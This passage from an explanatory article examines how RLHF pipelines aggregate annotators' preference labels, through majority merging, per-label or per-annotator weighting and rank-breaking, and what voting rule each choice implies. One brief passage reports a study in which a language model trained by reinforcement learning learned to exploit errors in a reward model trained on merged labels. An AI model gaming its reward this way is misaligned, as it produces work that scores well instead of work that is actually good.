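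| 5 | 0.683 | 1.37 | 1.32 | A |
| 9 | 0.733 | 1.47 | 1.27 | A |
| 101 | 0.980 | 1.96 | 1.02 | A |

A overtakes B once panels side with the majority more than two-thirds of the time, which requires at least five people per panel. If the population were split 51 to 49 instead, panels would need about 460 people. At the panel sizes developers can afford, merging moves the rule only part of the way from Borda to Copeland, and the outcome of a close contest can depend on how many annotators they hired.

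Larger panels also exaggerate the margin. If 60 per cent of the population prefers one option in a pair, the majority vote of a three-person panel favours it 64.8 per cent of the time. A model that fits those votes learns a reward gap of 0.61 for the pair instead of 0.41. With five-person panels, the gap is 0.77.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses the same effect in logistic regression, assuming that all annotators apply one true standard and differ only through random error. Training on every label recovers the correct coefficients. Training on majority labels from m annotators inflates them by a factor that grows as √m, so the model becomes overconfident. The variance of the estimated classifier also falls faster when all labels are kept, as 1/m rather than 1/√m.

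When the model of annotators' errors is wrong, extra labels on each item stop reducing the variance if developers keep them separate, but merging them still reduces it as 1/√m. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in merging when nobody can model the errors correctly. Their argument assumes that annotators judge by a shared standard, so it gives less support to merging when annotators want different things.

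### Which datasets merge labels?

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce votes to majority labels and treat the remaining votes as noise. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a method similar to majority voting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes sending each pair of responses to three to five annotators, keeping the three most similar judgements, and rounding their average to the nearest whole number. The researchers dropped the 10 per cent of tasks on which those three judgements were more than two points apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) follows the same procedure.

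Averaging takes some account of how strongly annotators feel, which a majority vote does not. But removing outliers can discard dissent before the average is taken, and the final filter deletes the most disputed pairs. These steps raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference to 0.843 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure covers only the judgements left after much of the disagreement had been removed.

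MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, keeps four labels on each pair, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts, so researchers can compare the majority label each group would produce. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed and the two experts also agreed. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. These were probably the easier cases, since the two experts disagreed on about half of the full dataset.

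Both groups nevertheless produced the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the responses. Opposite errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a model's overall win rate. A reward model trains on the individual pairs, so Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect it, though the study didn't train one.

### Do reward models register a split?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how merging affects trained reward models. They obtained the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. They classed a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. After examining samples by hand, they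 attributed most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguous prompts, and less of it to annotator error.

For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on merged labels and another on every label, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They then calculated the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher in about 500 pairs it had not trained on. A probability of 0.5 would mean the model scored both responses equally.

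| Type of pair | MultiPref, merged | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear agreement on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Merging made the models more confident on every type of pair, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref, the model trained on merged labels was slightly more confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones.

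Keeping every label reduced confidence almost uniformly, so the models still barely distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried using small reward gaps to detect diverging pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the MultiPref models scored 0.458 with merged labels and 0.438 with all labels. The theory describes the pairs in the training data, so these scores don't contradict it. On a new pair, the network must predict from the text whether people would disagree. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread of rewards for each response scored 0.615.

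Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, found a similarly weak signal with a version of DPO that estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or uninformative. On MultiPref, the average weight on "uninformative" was only slightly higher for disputed pairs (0.090) than for unanimous ones (0.081).

Later experiments suggest that the extra confidence can do harm even when accuracy does not fall. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on either merged labels or the share of votes for each response. When they trained on MultiPref, merging raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7 to 75.9 per cent but lowered it on a second benchmark, PPE-P, from 59.3 to 57.1 per cent. When they trained on HelpSteer3, merging lowered accuracy on both. Merging also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.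 On PPE-P, for example, it raised the average squared error of the MultiPref model's probabilities from 0.236 to 0.295.

Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward model scoring the responses in place of human judges. With the reward model trained on merged labels, response quality soon began to fall because the language model had learned to exploit errors in the reward. Quality held up better with the reward model trained on vote shares. The two reward models performed about equally well when used only to pick the best of several finished responses.

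## Does each annotator get one vote, or does each label?

When developers keep every label and add up the losses, each label gets one vote. An annotator who supplies twice as many labels as a colleague therefore has twice the influence. If developers instead average the loss over each annotator's labels and then over annotators, each annotator gets one vote.

Let n_i be the number of labels from annotator i, and let L_i be the average Bradley–Terry loss on those labels. The two objectives are

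Per label: Σ n_i·L_i / Σ n_i

Per annotator: Σ L_i / (number of annotators).

Both belong to a larger family,

Σ n_i^α·L_i / Σ n_i^α,

in which an annotator's total weight grows as a power of their label count. Setting α = 1 gives the per-label average and α = 0 the per-annotator average. At α = 1/2, someone with four times as many labels has twice the weight.

If each annotator judges every pair equally often, every pair has the same total weight. The loss therefore still ranks responses by Borda score, with each annotator's votes multiplied by that annotator's weight. Suppose that in the five-annotator profile, the three people who prefer A each submit their ranking twice, while the two who prefer B each submit theirs once.

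| Averaging | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per label (α = 1) | 12 | 10 | 2 | A |
| α = 1/2 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2 | A |
| Per annotator (α = 0) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

The winner changes at an α of about 0.42, although the annotators' opinions are the same in every row. A's win in the first row depends on which annotators submitted more labels. If B's supporters had submitted twice instead, B would have won by 11 to 6.

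### When one person supplies most of the labels

Suppose one of ten annotators gives 910 labels and the other nine give 10 each. The prolific annotator has 91 per cent of the weight under per-label averaging and 10 per cent under per-annotator averaging.

Giving each annotator an equal vote reduces statistical precision. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of a single label and the sums run over all labels. This is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average, if every label carried independent error of the same size. Per-annotator averaging reduces 1,000 labels to an effective 111, because one annotator's vote is spread over 910 of them. The same formula, applied to annotators' total weights, gives an effective number of annotators.

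| Averaging | Prolific annotator's share | Effective labels | Effective annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per label (α = 1) | 91% | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| α = 1/2 | 51% | 344 | 3.4 |
| Per annotator (α = 0) | 10% | 111 | 10 |

Which column matters more depends on why labels differ. Write W_i for annotator i's share of the total weight. The variance of the estimated vote share is then

(variance between people)·ΣW_i² + (variance within a person)·Σ(W_i²/n_i).

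In the example, per-label averaging multiplies the variance between annotators by 0.829 and the variance within an annotator by 0.001. Per-annotator averaging multiplies them by 0.1 and 0.009, so it gives the more precise estimate once the variance between annotators exceeds about 1 per cent of the variance within an annotator. This assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the population and that how much they work is unrelated to what they think. If annotators share one standard and differ only through random error, the variance between them is zero and per-label averaging is better.

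The choice depends partly on the annotators' role. One vote per label suits annotators who report a fact that all of them can judge equally well. Coyne's third role, in which annotators have authority as a representative sample of the public, fits one vote per person. But equal votes can't correct for unrepresentative recruitment, and Coyne notes that annotators who speak for a community, or hold authority over the system, may need further weights based on group membership.

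Some datasets largely avoid the problem by design. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For the seven pairs of similar prompts they examined, the dataset contains 673 of the 700 possible pairs of ratings, so averaging by annotator or by label would give nearly the same result. The two averages probably differ more when people choose how much work to do. Annotators who rank more responses at a time also contribute more labels, because training usually splits rankings into pairs.

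### Equal people, merged data and fake accounts

Per-label averaging treats labels anonymously but not annotators, so the winner can change when two people swap opinions. In the earlier profile, A's three supporters each submit two rankings and A wins by 12 to 10. If one of them swaps opinions with one of B's supporters, and each still submits the same number of rankings as before, B wins by 11 to 10, even though three people still prefer A and two prefer B. Per-annotator averaging passes this test because B wins by 7 to 6 both before and after the swap.

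Both rules satisfy reinforcement when two separate groups of people merge, because the groups' weighted scores are summed. Per-annotator averaging can violate it when developers merge two batches of labels from the same people.

| | Labels for X, batch 1 | Labels for X, batch 2 | Both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 of 1 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Second annotator | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 11 |
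| Average of the two shares | 70% | 70% | 45% |

X wins in each batch but loses in the combined data. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every part of a dataset reverses in the whole. Within each batch, the annotator with one label has as much influence as the one with ten. Per-label averaging avoids this reversal, since Y wins in both batches and in the combined data.

The rules can also be manipulated in different ways. B leads the original five-annotator profile by 7 to 6, and two extra copies of the ranking A, B, C would put A ahead by 10 to 9. Under per-label averaging, one of A's supporters can add these copies by submitting the ranking two more times. Under per-annotator averaging, the repeats have no effect, but the same person could open two more accounts and submit the ranking from each.

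No value of α prevents both tactics. Submitting k times as many labels multiplies an annotator's weight by k^α. Spreading a fixed number of labels evenly over k accounts multiplies the weight by k^(1 − α). The product of these two factors is always k, so any change to α that weakens one tactic strengthens the other. In the ten-annotator example, the prolific annotator could divide the 910 labels among 91 accounts and recover 91 per cent of the weight under per-annotator averaging. Giving each person an equal vote therefore requires some check on identity. A company that pays contractors by name already has one, but a public chatbot that collects anonymous clicks may not.

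### Prolific annotators may see different prompts

Changing the weights of annotators can also change the weights of topics. Suppose the annotator with 910 labels is a programmer who judges only answers about code, while the other nine judge only medical answers. Per-annotator averaging cuts the weight of code from 91 to 10 per cent. If the resulting model writes worse code, we couldn't infer from that whether the programmer's opinions were unusual.

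Giving annotators equal weight across the dataset can also give them unequal weight on a single pair. Suppose the prolific annotator and two of the others each label the same pair once. Their labels count equally under per-label averaging, but per-annotator averaging gives the prolific annotator's label 1/91 of the weight of either colleague's, because it divides each label's weight by the number of labels that person gave across the whole dataset.

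If a prompt has only one label, that label's weight matters only because labels on similar prompts compete to shape the shared network.

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators would remove the confound on average. Without random assignment, developers can compare prolific and occasional annotators on prompts that both groups judged, or rescale the weights so that each topic keeps its original share of the total weight. A separate rescaling within each training batch can upset that balance.

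### What anonymous labels hide

Even when annotators have equal weight, a model still has to compromise between people who want different things. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, illustrate this with two imaginary coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each label, a randomly chosen drinker compares two coffees at random temperatures, and the dataset records the preference but not whose it was. The researchers simulated these labels and trained a model that assumed they all came from a single annotator. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys.

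Lukewarm coffee does well because, like B in the five-annotator profile, it is rarely anyone's last choice. The iced-coffee drinker and the hot-coffee drinker each prefer it to the other's favorite.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model. They simulated one annotator who favoured short sentences and another who favoured long ones, and training on the mixed labels produced many medium-length sentences. When they instead simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both kinds. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which label, but the same approach failed on the language model.

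Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per person cannot reveal the mix of opinions, even with infinitely many people. In their model, an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or formality, and people differ in their weights. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every pair of responses splits them 50 to 50, whether they feel strongly or barely care.

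One choice from three responses can reveal more than a choice between two. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 for half the population, and 2, 0 and −2 for the other half. If people choose each response with probability proportional to e^reward, the medium answer gets 1/(1 + e² + e^−2), or about 12 per cent of first choices. If everybody were indifferent, it would get 33 per cent. Pairwise votes would be even in either case. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics that one such choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights people give to the responses' features, provided that there are unlimited people, the features vary enough and some mild conditions hold. A real reward model is not a weighted sum of a few known features, so the theorem is more a guide to what data to collect than a guarantee.

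### Two labels from the same person

Knowing that two labels came from one person also helps. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, aim for the response with the highest average reward across types of annotator. They prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average reward if there are at least two types. The earlier example of V and W showed this for annotators who always choose the response they prefer, and their proof extends it to any continuous model of noisy choice.

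For two responses x and y, let d be the average reward gap across annotators and V the variance of that gap. Shirali and colleagues approximate the share of votes for x as

σ(d) + ½·σ''(d)·V,

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO uses only the first term. When d is positive, σ''(d) is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote towards 50 per cent and DPO underestimates the gap. The second term corrects for this, but standard estimation methods cannot recover V from anonymous data.

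Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of 2 in favour of x, and the rest are indifferent. The average gap is 1. The first group chooses x 88 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, so x gets 69 per cent of the votes, from which DPO infers a gap of only 0.80. If two randomly chosen people label this pair independently, both choose x with probability 0.69², or 0.477. If one randomly chosen person labels it twice, independently, they choose x both times with probability (0.88² + 0.5²)/2, or 0.513. The difference, 0.036, is the variance in people's probabilities of choosing x. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function at d gives an estimate of V. Solving the corrected equation then gives a gap of 1.01, close to the true average.

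Annotators rarely judge the same pair of responses twice, so Shirali and colleagues train a second network on any two labels from the same person, even if the labels are for different prompts. The network learns to predict how likely one person is to give both labels, and it can then do this for the same pair entered twice.

The approximation works best when disagreement is moderate. If half the annotators have a gap of 4 and half a gap of −1, the average is 1.5, but the corrected equation's only solution is negative. In a simulation with three types of annotator, DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, even though average reward peaked on either side. The correction moved the model towards the two peaks, and increasing the correction beyond its theoretically recommended strength moved the model closer still.

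If every type of annotator labels every pair, a loss can find the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when all the types agree, the odds that they prefer x are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. In the example above, both types prefer x with probability 0.44 and y with probability 0.06. The ratio is e², so the gaps sum to 2 and average 1, which is the correct value.

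This exactness requires discarding data. In that example the two types disagree half the time, and the loss ignores those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly must discard the disagreements if it is to find the best average reliably. They tested their loss on HH-RLHF, after replacing its labels with those of three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels matched the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, compared with 93.9 per cent for those trained with the new loss. For DPO, the new loss raised the figure from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out much of the effect of discarding data.

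### Learning who belongs together

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each person or group, then combine the rewards. This differs from per-annotator averaging, which gives each person's votes equal weight but still produces Borda scores. The main obstacle to training separate models is that one person rarely supplies enough labels. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) address this in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They either share one feature-extraction network across all annotators and learn only a short list of weights for each person, or group similar annotators together.

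EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, learns the groups and their language models at the same time. It first uses all of an annotator's labels to estimate the probability that the annotator belongs to each group. It then trains each group's model on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The method counts each person once when it estimates a group's size but counts every label when it trains the group's model, so a member who labels a lot can still dominate the group.

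To combine the groups, Chidambaram and colleagues look for a single model that minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. A group of ten people then has as much protection as a group of a thousand. Comparisons can't support the simpler rule of maximising the lowest group reward, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits the comparisons equally well but can change which group appears worst off. Adding the constant doesn't change regret or the ranking of models by average reward.

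Averages can also give too much influence to consistent annotators. A Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a person's reward gaps from how consistently that person chooses, so a careful annotator with mild preferences can end up with larger gaps, and more influence on the average, than a careless annotator with strong preferences.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that a group with 51 per cent of the votes can determine the whole outcome. They want the probability of each response to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Drawing one annotator at random and using that person's favourite would achieve this exactly, but it requires knowing first choices, which can't always be inferred from pairwise vote shares.

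Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair is tied, and nobody ranks B first. If instead half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, every pair is still tied, but now nobody ranks A first.

Pairwise votes set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first. Those people vote for it in every contest, so their share cannot exceed its vote share in its worst contest. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the five-annotator profile, the limits are 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and zero for C, which match the true shares of first choices. In the two tied populations, each response has a limit of 50 per cent and gets a probability of one third, including the one that nobody ranks first.

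Such a rule can't also be Condorcet consistent, because it gives A, the Condorcet winner, a probability of 60 per cent instead of 100 per cent. It does limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. In the worst case, a group of 20 per cent can still raise that probability to 60 per cent.

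Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films chosen by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of votes, compared with 60 per cent for the proportional rule. But RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen, while the proportional rule chose every film with a probability of at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first.

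The method doesn't need annotator identities once it has the vote shares, but those shares show how many people prefer each response only if each person counts equally. Suppose one of ten annotators supplied 910 of the 1,000 labels and prefers one of two responses, while the other nine prefer the other. The first annotator's favourite would get a probability of 91 per cent if the shares were calculated per label, but only 10 per cent if they were calculated per annotator.

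### Giving some annotators no vote

Excluding an annotator is the same as setting that person's weight to zero. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement, so it selected voters partly by how they would vote. According to Coyne, Anthropic's early project did not filter workers by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a different test, consistency. They argue that many labels don't express a real preference, because people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot in response to the wording. Their evidence comes from PluriHarms and from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

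An annotator counted as inconsistent on two similar items if their ratings differed by at least 15 points. The inconsistency rate was 36 per cent in PluriHarms. In PRISM it was 20 per cent of 683 pairs in one analysis and 55 per cent of about 44,000 pairs in another, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. The PluriHarms rate also covers prompts that differ in substance, where unequal ratings may be reasonable. For prompts that made the same request in different words, 71 per cent of paired ratings were within 15 points and 17 per cent were more than 30 apart.

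Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A lower ratio means more consistent ratings within themes. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65. Excluding inconsistent annotators would therefore remove mostly the more permissive ones.

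The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the decision on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In a more detailed count, 17 decisions were reversed when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Since either restriction changes some decisions, a reversal is weak evidence that filtering corrected a mistake.

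The ratio is also an imperfect sign of carelessness. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, and a careful annotator will rate them differently. The ratios ran continuously from low to high, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted them well. Any cut-off for exclusion is therefore partly arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest lower weights as a milder alternative but leave open whether either approach produces better reward models.

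They also compared weighting cases equally with weighting annotators equally, though only on one summary statistic. Among 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator's ratings of an identical response differed by at least 15 points, the average difference was 34.96 points when each case counted equally and 33.17 when each annotator did. This small change is little evidence about the effect on training, because two ways of weighting can produce similar averages and still elect different winners. The average covers only cases selected for their large differences, and it measures the size of inconsistencies, not which response people preferred.

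Asking annotators some questions more than once would give developers better grounds for choosing weights, because it would show how much one person's answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250 to the cost. Where several people also judge the same items, developers could separate the variation within one person's answers from the differences between people. These two quantities determine whether per-label or per-annotator averaging is more precise.

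## What happens when rankings and ratings are split into pairs?

The Bradley–Terry loss works on one kind of ballot, a comparison of two responses. Annotators often rank or rate several responses instead, so developers have to convert these ballots into pairwise labels. The usual method, as Halpern and colleagues note, is all-pairs expansion, which creates one label for every pair of responses in the ranking. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 labels, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. An annotator who ranks nine responses therefore supplies six times as many labels as one who ranks four, though each filled in one ballot.

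### How much should a longer ranking count?

Developers can correct for the length of a ranking by scaling each label's weight. One way to compare the scaling options is to look at how hard a ranking pulls apart the rewards of its top and bottom responses. At the start of training, when all rewards are equal, the difference between the two responses' wins determines the strength of this pull. Under all-pairs expansion of a ranking of K responses, the top response wins K−1 comparisons and the bottom one wins none.

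| Scaling | Top–bottom gap, 4 responses | Top–bottom gap, 9 responses | Total weight, 4 responses | Total weight, 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Divide by the number of pairs | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by K−1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |

Each row equalises a different quantity. Without scaling, every comparison counts the same, whichever ballot it came from. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each ballot the same total weight, but the longer ranking spreads that weight over more pairs, so it separates its best and worst responses less than half as strongly as the shorter one does. Dividing by K−1 makes that separation equal across ballots.

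If everybody ranks the same responses to a prompt, scaling multiplies all the counts for that prompt by the same number, so it can't change the winner. It can change the winner when rankings differ in length. Suppose one annotator ranks nine responses, with a formal one at the top and a chatty one at the bottom. Two others each rank four responses to similar prompts, with a chatty one at the top and a formal one at the bottom. If formality is the only feature that affects the reward, and the remaining responses are neutral, the unscaled loss favours formality by 8 to 6. Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs favours chattiness by 1 to 0.22, and dividing by K−1 favours it by 2 to 1.

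InstructGPT used the second scaling for reasons unrelated to influence. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfit in a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons from their contractors' rankings into one dataset. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and a response ranked among nine appears in eight of them, so the model trained on it up to eight times. The researchers therefore kept all comparisons from a prompt together as one item in a training batch and divided their loss by the number of pairs. This improved predictions on held-out comparisons. It also reduced computation, because the model now processed each response once instead of once for every pair.

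Overfitting remains a general concern with reward models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took another precaution when they added Stanford SHP, a collection of preferences from online communities, to their training data, drawing at most five random pairs from each post. For posts with more than five pairs, this has the same effect on average as dividing by the number of pairs.

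### Three ways of pairing, three winners

Developers don't have to use every pair. Using all of them leads to the Borda rule, as the earlier proof showed, but other selections lead to different rules. The results for the next two selections are derived here and are not published theorems.

First, suppose that developers pair only the top response on each ballot with each of the rest. Let f(x) be the number of annotators who rank x first. The data then contain f(x) labels for x over y and f(y) labels for y over x. Annotators who rank neither of them first have no say in that contest. The loss on this pair is lowest when

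σ(r(x) − r(y)) = f(x) / (f(x) + f(y)), which means r(x) − r(y) = log f(x) − log f(y).

Setting r(x) = log f(x) for every response satisfies this equation on all pairs at once, so it minimises the total loss. The fitted reward is the logarithm of the first-place count, up to a constant, and the loss follows the plurality rule, in which each voter names one favourite and the candidate named most often wins. If a response has no first places, its reward falls without limit.

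Pairing the top response with one random rival gives the same result on average as pairing it with every rival. Each rival is chosen with probability 1/(K−1), so all the expected counts shrink by the same factor and the expected loss is minimized at the same point.

In the five-annotator profile, top-against-rest pairing therefore elects A by three first places to two, with a reward gap of log(3/2), while using all pairs elects B.

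Plurality picks the Condorcet winner here, but unlike Borda, it can elect a response that loses every pairwise contest. Suppose four annotators rank X over Y over Z, three rank Y over Z over X, and two rank Z over Y over X. X wins with four first places, although the other five annotators, a majority, prefer both Y and Z to X. Plurality also violates unanimity in a weak way, because if everyone ranks X first and Y second, no label shows that Y is better than Z.

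With DPO, the same reward makes the trained model's probability proportional to π_ref(x)·f(x)^(1/β). If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and β = 1, the trained model produces A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Drawing one annotator at random and using that person's favourite would give the same split. With β = 0.1, A's probability rises to 98 per cent.

The other common selection keeps one label from each ballot, the best response over the worst. The final rewards follow no simple formula, because different pairs of responses receive different numbers of labels. The first training step is easier to work out. From equal rewards, each label raises the winner and lowers the loser by the same amount, so after one step a response's reward is proportional to

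(ballots that rank it first) − (ballots that rank it last).

In the five-annotator profile, this gives A a score of 1, B a score of 2 and C a score of −3. With three responses, the score always equals the Borda score minus the number of annotators, so the two rules produce the same ranking. But the labels misrepresent the vote between A and B. The three annotators who prefer A to B all rank C last, so each contributes a label for A over C. The other two each contribute a label for B over A. B therefore beats A by 2 to 0 in the training data, although the annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 2.

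Later steps can change the order, because a win over a response with a high reward then counts for more than a win over one with a low reward. With four or more responses, even the first step can differ from Borda. Suppose three annotators rank X, W, Y, Z from best to worst, and two rank Y, W, Z, X.

| Response | All pairs (votes won) | Top against the rest (first places) | Best against worst (first minus last places) |
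|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The same five ballots produce a different winner under each method. With best-against-worst pairing, Y keeps its lead as training continues because it is never the rejected response in a label. W, which every annotator ranks second, appears in no label, so in a real model its reward would depend entirely on which of the other responses it resembled.

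### Which pairs recover a shared ranking?

Statisticians call the splitting of rankings into pairs rank-breaking. They assume that one set of true values θ underlies all the rankings, and they judge a selection of pairs by whether it recovers those values. They usually assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. In this model, an annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to e^θ, then picks the next from the rest in the same way, and so on down the list. A selection of pairs is consistent if the estimates converge to the true values as the number of rankings grows.

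Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013) that using all pairs is consistent, as is using every pair that includes one of the top k positions. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking is inconsistent unless all the true values are equal. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia then found the exact condition for consistency in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014), which is that a developer who compares the response in one position with any response below it must compare it with every response below it.

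Those two papers fit the values by matching averages rather than by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) proves the corresponding result for that loss. This result also requires the comparisons from any one position to have equal weight, though different positions can have different weights.

As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, suppose e^θ is 2 for A and 1 for both B and C, so the true odds of A over C are 2 to 1.

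| Pairs used | Odds of A over C in the labels | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Top against the rest | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours only | 5 to 3 | 0.51 |
| Best against worst | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |

Best-against-worst pairing exaggerates the gap between A and C because A is more likely than C to come first and less likely to come last. This pairing still puts the responses in the right order here, but DPO turns gaps into probabilities, so the error affects the trained model.

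The Plackett–Luce model assumes a particular, lopsided distribution of noise in annotators' judgements. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that if the noise is symmetric, as with a normal distribution, splitting a ranking into all its pairs is the only consistent way to split it. They also prove that pairing only the best item with the worst is inconsistent for a broad class of models that includes both cases. Using all pairs is therefore the safest choice for a developer who believes in a shared ranking but doesn't know the shape of the noise.

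Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairing the top-ranked item with each of the others must converge to the same rewards as using all pairs. If the two methods keep giving different rewards as rankings accumulate, the Plackett–Luce model is wrong, perhaps because annotators want different things. Developers who collect full rankings could easily run this comparison.

Khetan and Oh (2016) warn in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that splitting incomplete rankings into every available pair, with equal weights, can leave an error that no amount of data removes. In their example, a person's partial ordering of six items settles 13 of the 15 possible comparisons, but only 6 of those 13 are safe to use. The safe comparisons pair an item whose position relative to all the others is known with each item below it. Ratings with ties also form incomplete rankings, but Khetan and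 Oh assume that the pattern of missing comparisons is fixed in advance, which isn't true of ties.

Their method remains consistent if each person's comparisons have a different overall weight. With complete rankings from a single Plackett–Luce model, all three scalings in the first table therefore recover the same values and differ only in precision. With enough data, they lead to different winners only if the rankings don't follow that model.

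Splitting rankings into pairs can discard information even when the set of pairs is consistent. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), also by Khetan and Oh, considers incomplete rankings that place one group of items above another without ordering the items inside each group. Using pairs alone makes the computation much faster but loses considerable accuracy. Keeping larger groups together recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the amount of computation grows with the factorial of the size of the preferred group.

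### How widely used datasets form their pairs

UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues' dataset, contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Splitting each prompt's four responses into all six possible pairs would give 383,802 labels. Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on 340,025 pairs from the dataset, or 89 per cent of the possible pairs. The remaining pairs probably had equal ratings.

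In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the same ratings differently to train a small chatbot with DPO. They averaged the four ratings of each response, took the response with the highest average as the winner, and drew the loser at random from the other three. This is top-against-random pairing, so it leads to plurality. A single judge is not an electorate on any one prompt, but across similar prompts the model learns how often each kind of response comes first. Tunstall and colleagues chose a random loser over the lowest-rated response because it gave more varied data and a harder training task.

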